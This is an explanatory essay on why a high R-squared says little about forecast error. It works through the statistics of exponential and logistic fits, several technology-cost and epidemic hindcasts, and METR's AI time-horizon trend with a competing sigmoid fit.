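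With a dozen points, though, such patterns can easily appear by chance. If each residual were equally likely to fall above or below the line, independently of the others, the last three would share a sign a quarter of the time. False patterns are even more common when the residuals aren't independent, because one lucky advance can keep several later points above the line, which can be mistaken for curvature.

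Information criteria are a more formal approach. They reward a close fit and charge for each parameter. For least-squares fits, the two most common are:

AIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2p

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + p × ln(n)

RSS is the residual variation, n is the number of points and p is the number of parameters. The preferred form has the lowest value of the criterion used, either the Akaike information criterion (AIC) or the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). With twelve points, one extra parameter has to reduce the residual variation by at least 15% to lower the AIC and by 19% to lower the BIC. The usual small-sample correction to AIC raises its threshold to about 32%.

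That standard is hard to meet when the bend is slight. In the earlier example of the three-decade logistic, with twelve measurements and a residual factor of two, replacing the straight line with the correct curve reduces the residual variation by about 13% on average, while a useless extra parameter would have reduced it by 10%. So the exponential will usually score better on both criteria, even though the series has reached half of its ceiling. This result is appropriate, since the data contain too little information to justify a third parameter. A better AIC for the exponential therefore shows only that the bend is too small to detect, not that there is no bend.

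The criteria do much better when the measurements are precise. Without noise, a logistic would leave no residual variation and be selected immediately. The criteria also don't automatically favor the more flexible curve. But they compare only the forms the analyst included, and only over the period already observed. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on forecasting the energy transition, notes that different S-curves can fit the same history nearly equally well yet imply very different forecasts. He warns that R-squared can mislead here because such flexible curves naturally fit well, and he relies mainly on hindcasts to choose between them.

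A test for a break checks only whether the growth rate changed at some point. If the analyst knows the date of the suspected change in advance, the test simply compares one line with two joined segments. Usually the analyst picks the date by looking at the chart, which in effect means trying every date. The proper procedure is then to test every admissible date and compare the largest test statistic with a threshold high enough to allow for the search. This protects against finding breaks in noise but makes real breaks harder to detect. A segment needs several points before its slope means much, so with a dozen points only a handful of dates near the middle are admissible, and recent breaks, which are the most interesting, are the hardest to confirm. Correlated residuals can also produce a false break, just as they can produce a false arch.

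Enough data from after the inflection point will distinguish logistic from exponential growth. If the record of the noise-free logistic continues for as long after the inflection point as before it, the straight-line R² drops from 0.998 to 0.84 and the plateau is obvious. By then, the original exponential forecast is off by a factor of about 900.

### Fitted ceilings are no safer

Fitting a sigmoid to a rising trend is also an unreliable way to predict where it will stop, because early logistic growth is so close to exponential that its ceiling is hard to estimate. If the latest points are 5% below the early exponential, the estimated ceiling is 20 times the present level; if they are 10% below, it is 10 times. An error of five percentage points in the last few measurements can therefore double or halve the estimate. If the points lie on or above the exponential, the best-fitting ceiling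 is infinite.

To measure these errors, Wagenvoort simulated logistic growth with a known ceiling and modest noise, 50 measurements at a time, and fitted logistics to the part of the curve that a forecaster would have seen. His fitting method matched the way he had generated the noise. He repeated this 10,000 times for each stage of growth. When the series had reached 5% of its true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 of the true value, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55.

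He then tried ordinary nonlinear least squares on the raw values, the method many forecasters would use by default. The median estimate was better, at 0.7 times the true ceiling, but a quarter of the estimates were less than a fifth of that ceiling and another quarter were more than 20 times it.

The downward bias in the fitted ceiling lasted until 30 to 40% of the curve was visible. It also appeared with other kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve. The estimate of the early growth rate was roughly right at every stage when the fitting method matched the type of noise, because it requires only the slope of the early data. Wagenvoort thinks the bias in the ceiling may partly explain why forecasters have underestimated solar power and electric vehicles for so long. If growth really is logistic, anyone who fits a sigmoid early has reason to expect the true ceiling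 to be higher than the fitted one.

His simulations concern growth that certainly has a ceiling. Castro and colleagues examined a case where that was in doubt, the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, in a study later published in *PNAS*. Their model moves people between four groups: susceptible, confined, infected, and recovered or dead. Lockdown bends the curve of infections in every version of the model, so a visible bend is consistent with two outcomes. If the lockdown is strict enough, cases peak and decline. If it falls short of a threshold, growth slows and then settles into a second exponential with a lower rate, until the virus starts to run out of people to infect.

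Castro and colleagues fitted their model to Spain's daily counts up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into the lockdown. It fitted the past data well, but its forecast gave a 26% chance that the measures would produce a peak at all, and the 95% interval ranged from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. Cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't show that the 26% was wrong, because the government shut all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and Castro and colleagues think the closure may have been important.

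The team also generated complete, noise-free data from the model itself and fitted the model to the growing phase. A wide range of futures still remained compatible with the data, so bad data were not the main obstacle. Under the true parameters, the epidemic was out of control, but the fit left a 3% chance that it was under control. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range. Even after the real peak, the team's estimate of when confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

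Castro and colleagues also make a criticism of logistic and Gompertz curves that applies well beyond epidemics. These curves have a built-in ceiling, so they can't represent growth that slows without stopping. An analyst who fits one to a slowing series will always get a ceiling, even if the series is only shifting to slower exponential growth. Their own model is less restrictive, so its forecasts are vaguer.

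Other outbreaks suggest how long a forecaster has to wait before a turning point can be detected. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fits a flexible S-curve to the 2003 SARS epidemic in Toronto and puts the three turning points on 25 March, 27 April and 24 May. Each became detectable in daily data only 5 to 10 days later. For the second wave, the estimated final number of cases was 223 with data up to 25 May, 271 four days later and 249 by early June. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* finds similar behaviour for Zika in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, where the estimated final size stabilised only when the data ran slightly past the turning point. Technology trends often have a few measurements a year, so if they needed as many observations after the turning point as SARS did, the wait would be years.

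Knowing the mechanism behind the growth can shorten the wait before exponential growth can be told from its rivals. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and in Brazil their numbers fall sharply from May each year, so the epidemic's turning point probably had to come before then. Fixing the turning point at a plausible date made the estimates of the epidemic's final size converge. No statistic calculated from the case counts could have supplied this information, which came from mosquito biology. For a technology, the equivalent might be a physical limit, a budget that can't keep growing or the size of a market.

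A mechanism has to be right, and a good fit doesn't show that it is. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot thought that cooperation would keep raising the growth rate as the population grew, and 24 estimates spread over two millennia, up to 1958, fitted this mechanism to within 7%. Many present-day experts, according to Vesti.bg, instead attribute the boom to medicine, sanitation and better food supply, which let more children survive. Once fewer children die, families have fewer children, so this second mechanism predicts a slowdown.

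The histories of similar cases can also help, though the resulting forecasts are still very uncertain. Wagenvoort compiled 120 growth curves of past technologies and used their common features to constrain his forecasts, instead of relying on the fit to a single series. His median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today. His 90% interval runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours, a factor of 36.

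## How fit compares with forecast error in hindcasts

A curve can fit past data closely, and a forecast from it may still need an interval as wide as Wagenvoort's factor of 36. R² reflects only one of the four sources of forecast error, the scatter around the line, and measures it only relative to the range of the data.

### Four sources of error

Scatter is the gap between a single measurement and the trend. If it has no lasting effect, it adds the same amount to forecast error at every lead time. For example, if measurements typically differ from the trend by a factor of 1.5, scatter adds about that much error to a forecast for next year or for twenty years ahead.

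An error in the estimated slope produces a larger forecast error the further ahead the forecast reaches. Suppose an analyst overestimates the slope of a log-linear fit by 10%. When the actual quantity has grown tenfold, the forecast is too high by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26. When it has grown a thousandfold, the forecast is too high by a factor of about two.

Shocks can also accumulate. If a new generation of chips arrives a year late and the next generation builds on it, the rest of the series may run a year behind. Independent shocks of this kind partly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of the lead time.

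Finally, the trend itself can change. If growth slows permanently, the error increases every year after the slowdown, and no calculation that assumes a constant growth rate can put a limit on it.

R² carries some information about the slope if the scatter is independent from one measurement to the next. The standard error of the slope, as a share of the slope, is then √[(1 − R²) / (R²(n − 2))], where n is the number of points. With twelve points and an R² of 0.96, that is about 6%. But the formula fails, sometimes badly, when shocks accumulate.

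### A trend with accumulating shocks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, then:

y this year = y last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the steady yearly change, and the random shocks have a standard deviation of K. An ordinary log-linear fit treats each year's deviation from the line as temporary, while the random walk treats it as permanent.

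To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest value and add τ times the estimated drift, which is the average of the last m yearly changes. Two things can make this forecast wrong. The τ future shocks contribute a variance of τK². The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two gives the variance of the forecast error:

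K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Neither R² nor the drift appears in this formula. The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from the error in the slope. They are equal when the lead time is as long as the record, so a forecast thirty years ahead from thirty years of data has as much error from the slope as from future shocks. The formula assumes that the analyst knows K. If the analyst instead estimates K from the same m changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5 and about 1.07 when m is 30.

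Suppose a quantity follows a random walk with a drift of 0.2 a year and yearly noise K of 0.2, both in natural logs, and someone fits a straight line to 30 years of its logged values. The quantity grows by about 22% in a typical year. The average squared residual around the fitted line is about K² times the length of the record in years divided by 15, or 0.08. The typical residual is the square root of that, 0.28, which is a factor of 1.3. Drift contributes about 3 to the total variance of the logged values and the shocks about 0.2, so R² is about 1 − 0.08/3.2, or 0.975.

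The ten-year forecast is much less accurate than the fit suggests. Its error variance is 0.04 × (10 + 100/30) = 0.53, so the typical error is 0.73 in natural logs, or a factor of two. The 95% range extends about fourfold in either direction.

The standard regression formulas, applied to the same data, would give a 95% range of just under a factor of two either way. They would give a standard error for the slope of about 0.006 a year, while the slope's true uncertainty is about 0.04. The formulas treat the 31 points as independent evidence about the trend, but each point contains all the shocks that came before it.

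With a longer record of 60 years from the same process, R² rises to about 0.99, but the residual factor worsens from 1.3 to 1.5 because the random walk has had more time to drift from a straight line. The typical ten-year forecast error falls only slightly and is still a factor of two.

Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift and noise of 66 technologies, mostly using data from a Santa Fe Institute database. The table shows what the simple model implies for five of them. The R² values are approximate and describe a line fitted to the whole record. The changes and misses are factors that can apply in either direction.

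| Technology | Drift | Yearly noise | Implied R² | Expected ten-year change | Typical ten-year miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.2 | 1.07 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 150 | 2.4 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 90 | 3.9 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 4,400 | 35 |

Milk and DRAM have almost the same implied R², but a ten-year forecast typically misses by 7% for milk and by a factor of nearly four for DRAM. A higher ratio of drift to noise raises R², but forecast error depends on the noise itself. Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology improves, the noisier its progress tends to be, so technologies with similar ratios can have very different forecast errors. They knew of no prior reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that technological investment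 may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

The table also shows that a forecast can miss by a lot and still be useful. Anyone who assumed that transistor costs would stay the same for ten years would expect to be wrong by a factor of 150, so a forecast that is typically off by a factor of 2.4 is much better.

Real errors are larger than the simple formula implies. In the data, a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks reinforce each other instead of cancelling. Farmer and Lafond found that the model without this correlation underestimates squared errors by about a factor of two, so they added a correlation parameter and set it to match the observed errors. With that value, the typical ten-year error in the worked example rises from a factor of two to about 2.7, and the 95% range widens from fourfold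 to about sevenfold.

### A hindcast of processor clock speed

The clock speed of a processor is the number of cycles it completes each second, and for over thirty years it rose by orders of magnitude. A simple hindcast fits a log-linear trend to the clock speeds of chips released up to 2004 and compares its forecast for 2024 with the speeds of chips released that year. A more thorough one repeats the test from many cut-off dates and groups the errors by lead time.

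Here are the approximate launch speeds of twelve Intel processors, in megahertz, with the values of a log-linear fit.

| Year | Processor | Clock speed | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 4004 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 1974 | 8080 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1978 | 8086 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 1982 | 286 | 6 | 9.0 |
| 1985 | 386 | 16 | 19 |
| 1989 | 486 | 25 | 50 |
| 1993 | Pentium | 66 | 134 |
| 1995 | Pentium Pro | 200 | 219 |
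| 1997 | Pentium II | 300 | 357 |
| 1999 | Pentium III | 500 | 583 |
| 2000 | Pentium 4 | 1,500 | 745 |
| 2004 | Pentium 4, later version | 3,800 | 1,990 |

The line rises 28% a year, with an R² of 0.97 and a residual factor of 1.6. Extended to 2024, it gives about 268 gigahertz. Intel's fastest desktop processor of that year, the Core i9-14900KS, reached 6.2 gigahertz, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 43.

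Other reasonable calculations give larger errors than this one. The line passes well below the 2004 chip, and a forecaster at the time might have preferred to start from the latest measurement, as the random-walk method does. Starting from 3.8 gigahertz and applying the average growth rate since 1971 for twenty years gives 674 gigahertz, which is too high by a factor of 109. Growth was faster from 1993 to 2004, and extending that rate would have given about 6,000 gigahertz, nearly a thousand times too high. All three factors would roughly double if the forecasts were compared with the chip's base speed of 3.2 gigahertz instead of its short-term maximum of 6.2.

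Plotting the residuals in 2004 would not have helped. They are positive at the beginning, negative in the middle and positive at the end, which is the pattern of accelerating growth. An analyst who noticed this would have had reason to raise the forecast just before growth nearly stopped.

Faster clocks produced more heat than manufacturers could practically remove from a chip, so they added more processor cores instead. Between 2004 and 2024, the top clock speed rose by about 2.5% a year. Nearly all of the forecast error therefore came from a change in the trend.

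Moving the cut-off to 1993 reverses the direction of the error. A line fitted to the first seven chips has an R² of 0.98 and forecasts 513 megahertz for 2004. The actual figure was 3,800, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 7.4 after eleven years. Two lines for the same technology, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.97, therefore produced a large underestimate and a much larger overestimate.

The random-walk formula would have conveyed the risk better. The jumps between successive chips imply yearly noise of about 0.15 decades, or a factor of 1.4. After allowing for the small number of chips, the 95% range for 2024 extends roughly a factor of 80 either side of 674 gigahertz. The outcome is just below the bottom of that range, and including the correlation between shocks that Farmer and Lafond found would have widened the range enough to include it. But a range that covers both a near halt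 and a further rise of several orders of magnitude would have been little help to anyone planning a computer for 2024.

Transistor counts per chip kept growing, and extrapolating them worked much better over a short period. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review by Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), includes a study that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later measurements fell inside the study's prediction intervals. In 2004, clock speeds and transistor counts both had long histories of exponential growth, and the physical limits of each were a better guide to which would continue than how closely either trend had been fitted.

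A hindcast of one technology with one or two cut-off dates is only anecdotal evidence. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* lists using a large sample of forecast errors and setting criteria in advance as commonly accepted procedures, and notes that forecasters often violate such principles, even in academic work. Tsai and colleagues read the full text of 327 articles on extrapolating technology trends and kept only 25. To qualify, an article had to describe its methods and data clearly and test its forecasts on held-back data with some measure of error.

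### Six laws and 62 technologies

The largest early comparison came from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected annual cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources, with records of between 10 and 39 years. They then tested six proposed laws of how costs fall:

| Law | What it uses to predict cost |
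|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

Moore's law here means any exponential fall in cost over time, which is what the log-linear fit describes. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, predicts that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The team hindcast every technology with every law, from each possible cut-off date.

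The researchers dropped the Nordhaus model before the final comparison. It had fitted the past well, but its forecasts had large and inconsistent errors, which they took as a sign of overfitting. The model includes Moore's law and Wright's law as special cases, so its R² could not have been lower than theirs.

The model that used both time and cumulative production forecast badly because the two usually rise together. Suppose the logarithm of cumulative production grows by 0.1 a year while the logarithm of cost falls by 0.1. The model can attribute the whole fall to time or to production. It can also combine a yearly rise of 0.4 due to time with a yearly fall of 0.5 due to production. These three versions fit the data equally well. If production growth then halves, the first predicts that the log of cost will keep falling by 0.1 a year, the second that it will fall by 0.05, and the third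 that it will rise by 0.15. With real data, small amounts of noise determine which version the fitting procedure selects.

The other five laws performed similarly, based on 37,745 forecast errors in total. Wright's law was the most accurate, followed closely by Moore's law. Goddard's law did worse at short lead times, and the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen model did worse at long ones. Nagy and colleagues attribute that model's weaker long-range forecasts to its extra parameter, which makes overfitting more likely.

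They report the square root of the logarithmic error, which starts at about 0.17 and grows by about 0.025 a year. They describe this growth as 2.5% a year, which is easy to misread as the forecasts getting 2.5% worse each year. Squaring the root and undoing the base-10 logarithm gives a typical miss of about 9% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

The R² values of the exponential fits to the same 62 technologies varied widely. Nagy and colleagues describe the fits as ranging from very good to rather poor, and note that many of the series are short or noisy. Some of the most accurate forecasts were for beer, sodium, aluminium and refined cane sugar, which tend to have small errors because their costs change slowly. Farmer and Lafond later excluded refined cane sugar from their own tests because its rate of improvement wasn't statistically significant,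 so a technology can be among the easiest to forecast without having a clear trend.

### Better fits in forecasting competitions

The Nordhaus model is an extreme case of a pattern that researchers have found in many other fields. Since 1979, Spyros Makridakis and others have run large comparisons in which they score forecasting methods against data the forecasters haven't seen. *The M3-Competition* (2000), by Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, reports the third main competition in this series.

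The competition used 3,003 time series. According to the International Institute of Forecasters, 1,428 were monthly, 756 quarterly, 645 yearly and 174 at other intervals. Their subjects included industry, finance, population and the wider economy. Machine Learning Mastery's *Comparing Classical and Machine Learning Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* quotes a passage from the report concluding that sophisticated methods can fit historical data better than simple ones without necessarily forecasting better.

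Later reviews support this view. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) write that forecasters once wrongly assumed that the model with the best fit would also forecast most accurately. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, in *Statistical and machine learning forecasting methods*, consider the rejection of this assumption one of the two main changes in attitude that empirical studies brought to the field.

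Flexible methods fit better partly because they fit noise, so fit is a poor way to rank methods. A worse fit is not desirable in itself, though. A straight line, for example, would fit a strongly seasonal series badly and also forecast it badly.

Despite their size, the competitions provide limited evidence about technology trends, because most of their series don't grow by orders of magnitude and most of the forecasts reach only months or a few years ahead. They also compare methods on the same series, whereas a reader of a technology chart usually sees one method with one R². The hindcasts of technology costs are more relevant to trends that run for decades.

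### How well the random walk described real errors

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula with hindcasts on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only the six most recent years of data, which contain five yearly changes. Such a short window doesn't produce the best possible forecasts, but it leaves many later years to test them on. A technology with 38 years of data, such as the transistor, allows 528 forecasts. The full data set allows 8,212, of which 6,391 are for lead times of up to 20 years.

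The 6,391 forecasts are not independent tests, because forecasts from neighbouring years use much of the same data and one unexpected price change affects many of them. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of data sets of the same size, applied the same procedure to each, and checked whether the real errors were within the range of the simulated ones.

The errors grew with lead time almost exactly as the formula predicts, as long as the model included the correlation between shocks. Once rescaled for each technology's noise and for lead time, the errors of all 53 technologies also followed nearly the same bell-shaped distribution. The method is therefore useful for new forecasts, because an analyst can estimate a technology's noise from its own history and has evidence from many others that the resulting error range is about right.

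Forecast errors fell as the window of past data lengthened from 4 yearly changes to 16, as they should if growth rates are stable. On average, the random walk forecast better than a regression of log cost on time, especially at short lead times. The regression starts its forecast from the fitted line, which may be far from the latest measurement.

At lead times beyond about eleven years, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast. Fewer technologies have records long enough to test this, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

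Farmer and Lafond write that their data contain several clear structural breaks, meaning dates when a trend changed. They didn't model the breaks, but they still counted forecasts that crossed one, which widened the measured errors. They conclude that such changes are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting. Their comparison of thousands of forecasts with what happened is the best evidence that exponential trends in technology costs have often continued long enough to be worth extrapolating, and a high R² on each of the 53 series would not have established that.

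The sample probably makes the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than a real forecaster's would have been. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and excluded 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting from the early part of a record couldn't have known which trends would fade or reverse. The database also includes only cost histories that researchers chose to publish, and people are more likely to study a technology that has made steady progress. It doesn't include clock speed, which is a measure of performance rather than cost, and forecast errors for such measures might be larger or smaller.

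In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) applied similar tests to Wright's law, using 51 of the same technologies. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by using actual future production in each hindcast. Its forecasts were only slightly more accurate than those of the exponential trend, and when one method made a large error, the other usually did too.

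The similarity arises because production has tended to grow exponentially. Cumulative production grows even more smoothly, because summing over the years averages out fluctuations. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises in a nearly straight line, predicting cost from cumulative production is almost the same as predicting it from the date. The two laws therefore fit the past about equally well, but their predictions would differ if a government doubled the rate of production growth. Wright's law, read as cause and effect, predicts that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law predicts that they would keep falling at the same rate. Lafond and colleagues stress that the causal link between production and cost remains unproven.

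They also found evidence in their data that a high R² can be misleading. Two unrelated series that both wander can appear closely connected, so a common rule of thumb treats a regression as possibly spurious if its Durbin-Watson statistic is lower than its R². The Durbin-Watson statistic measures whether successive residuals are related. It is near 2 when they are unrelated and near 0 when each is close to the one before. About half the technologies failed this check when the team regressed the logarithm of cost on the logarithm of cumulative production in the usual way, so they modelled yearly changes instead of levels.

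### The solar forecast for 2020

Nagy and colleagues also extrapolated the cost of electricity from household solar panels, using data from 1977 to 2009. They forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The ranges show the expected size of the error, not 95% limits, so outcomes outside them should be fairly common.

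Solar costs had recently risen above the long-term trend, partly because of more expensive materials, and industry experts expected the increase to be temporary. The team forecast from the trend line instead of the latest value, so the forecast began with a sharp drop.

By 2020, unsubsidised household solar power in the United States generally cost more than 10 cents, near or above the top of the range. Nagy and colleagues put the cost of large-scale solar power at about two-thirds of the household cost, so their forecast implies about 4 cents for large plants, with a range of roughly 2 to 8. New large plants averaged about 6 cents worldwide by 2020. By this comparison, the central forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.5, a typical error for an eleven-year lead time. The forecast can't be scored exactly because the cost of solar electricity depends on sunshine, interest rates and local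 installation prices, which the forecast didn't specify.

Panel prices are easier to define. Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price of solar modules would keep falling about 10% a year from 82 cents per watt in 2013, which implies 41 cents in 2020. Modules sold for roughly 20 to 25 cents by then, so the forecast was too high by a factor of nearly two. Their formula, with correlated shocks, gives a typical error of a factor of 1.8 for a seven-year forecast.

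The two forecasts erred in opposite directions, though both concerned solar power and ended in the same year. Panel prices fell faster than expected, but a household also pays for wiring, labour and permits. Farmer and Lafond had already noted that the costs of the rest of the system were falling more slowly than panel costs.

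## The R-squared of METR's time-horizon trend

METR's time-horizon trend is a far shorter record than the solar price series, and people use it to forecast larger changes. Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to 12 frontier AI models released over six years, then extended it to estimate when an AI system might complete software tasks that take a person a month. They justify the exponential partly by its R² of at least 0.96.

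### From test results to a straight line

METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. Of the 170 tasks in the original set, 66 take one to 30 seconds, 97 take one minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems with a fixed rating of eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, or a researcher's estimate if there is no usable time. Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure.

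Models succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, METR fits this curve:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths, so it gives no evidence about whether the horizons of successive models will level off.

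OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3 (April 2025) has one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues regress the logarithm of the horizon on the release date and get a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They fit the trend only to frontier models, leaving out four near-frontier models they also tested, so the series benefits from selection as a chart of records does.

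### What 0.96 amounts to

The rise from 2 seconds to 110 minutes is a factor of 3,300, or about 3.5 orders of magnitude. By the range formula, an R² of 0.96 implies a residual factor of about 1.6, and the R² of 0.98 that critics of the trend quote implies about 1.4. At one doubling every 207 days, the typical model is therefore three to five months ahead of or behind the line. Using the 12 actual release dates instead of evenly spaced ones gives almost the same result.

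METR's trend line describes six years of progress well, but its R² is measured against a flat baseline that would typically miss the same points by a factor of about ten.

R² also does not reflect any error that all the points share. In a January note on the limits of the metric, METR (2026) puts the usual error bars on a single model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. Much of this error is common to all the models. If the tasks are easy for their length, every horizon comes out too high and the whole line moves up, while R² stays the same. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in the horizon of any one model.

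A shared error of this kind has a limited effect on long-range forecasts. If every horizon were too high by a factor of ten, the forecast date for any given horizon would move by less than two years at the 207-day doubling time. An error in the growth rate matters more, and a high R² is only weak evidence that the rate hasn't recently changed.

### The argument against more parameters

Kwa and colleagues explain in an appendix that they chose an exponential because it fits very well, while linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly. They add that, with only 12 AI models and a two-parameter fit that already has such a high R², more complicated curves "would be more likely to overfit than to give accurate predictions".

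The comparison with the linear and hyperbolic curves is useful evidence because the simplest versions of both also have two parameters, so the exponential's better fit doesn't come from extra flexibility. The worry about overfitting is also reasonable, as the Nordhaus model's poor forecasts showed, but the reason for it is that there are only 12 points. The high R² adds little, since a third parameter would have been even harder to estimate if the points had scattered more widely. And even if a more complicated curve forecasts badly, the simple one may too.

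Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that a double exponential, whose growth rate keeps rising, can come arbitrarily close to an ordinary exponential. The early part of a logistic curve also looks very similar to an exponential, and they consider it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau" without signs of levelling off.

METR's sensitivity analysis puts a one-month horizon at around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. METR notes in the caption that the interval leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which account for most of its uncertainty about the forecast. Training models to act as agents, or automating AI research, might speed the trend up, while limits on computing power might slow it down.

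METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes new measurements, gives a less careful reason for rejecting the logistic. It calls the curve a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but a logistic can fit the same logarithms at least as well as an exponential. The page then raises a valid objection, that small differences in the data can produce wildly different fitted ceilings.

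### Testing the trend backwards and forwards

The paper comes closest to a hindcast when it compares the trend among recent models with the trend after older models are added. METR first measured models from 2023 and 2024, using only tasks longer than about a minute. With two 2025 models added, those data gave a doubling time of 172 days. METR then wrote very short tasks so that it could measure GPT-2 and other early models, and the full record gave a doubling time of 207 days. Kwa and colleagues consider the difference within the margin of error.

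This comparison is better evidence than R² because the early models were not used in the 172-day fit. But it is a loose test, since the two rates imply total growth that differs by a factor of about 2.8 over the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It also shows only that the recent trend roughly matched the older one, while a forecaster needs to know whether the recent trend will continue.

A small forward hindcast is possible with published values. Eight of the ten frontier models released before 2025 had these horizons:

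- GPT-2, 2 seconds
- GPT-3.5, 30 seconds
- GPT-4, 4 minutes
- GPT-4 (November 2023 version), 8.6 minutes
- GPT-4o, 9.2 minutes
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18 minutes
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version), 29 minutes
- o1, 39 minutes

The values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are rounded figures from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the rest come from Kwa and colleagues. A log-linear fit to these values has an R² of 0.975, a residual factor of 1.4 and a doubling time of 208 days, almost identical to METR's. The table compares the fit's forecasts with METR's later estimates.

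| Model | Release | Forecast (minutes) | METR's estimate (minutes) | Forecast too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 44 | 92 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 64 | 137 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 92 | 289 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 117 | 719 | 6.1 |

The estimates for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which listed them when GPT-5 came out. The value for o3 is 92 minutes instead of 110 because it reflects a different version of METR's analysis. The last row is also not fully comparable, because METR had enlarged its task collection by then. The new collection raised o3's horizon by a factor of 1.3, to 121 minutes, and dividing the last miss by that factor reduces it to about 4.7.

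All four forecasts are too low. The first miss, only four months after the data end, is larger than the residual factor. Starting from o1's measured horizon instead of the fitted line would have raised every forecast by a factor of 1.4, which isn't enough to close the gaps. The standard regression formula gives a 95% range of a little over a factor of three either way. Opus 4.5 is just inside that range, and Opus 4.6 is well outside it.

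These four misses probably all happened because progress sped up, so they count for much less than four independent failures. Kwa and colleagues had already found that o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend and that growth since 2024 seemed faster, but they had too few models to rule out chance.

### A sigmoid through the same points

While the exponential trend was predicting horizons that were too short, its critics argued that growth was about to slow. In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania published *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so by their fit, growth was already slowing.

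The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Both figures are in squared minutes, so the typical errors are about 5 and 18 minutes. The sigmoid's large advantage depends on the scale used to measure the errors.

When R-squared is calculated on raw minutes, the same proportional error adds to the squared error in proportion to the square of the horizon. A curve that doubles GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes has a squared error of 18,769 there. Doubling GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds gives a squared error of about 0.001, which is 17 million times smaller. A curve can therefore be wrong by large factors about every model before 2024 with almost no reduction in R-squared, provided that it passes close to the last few points. Those points rose almost in a straight line on the raw scale, as the middle of a sigmoid does.

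The exponential was also at a disadvantage because METR had fitted it to logarithms, while the sigmoid's three parameters were fitted to minimise the same error used to compare the two curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the curves "not directly comparable" and the comparison unfair.

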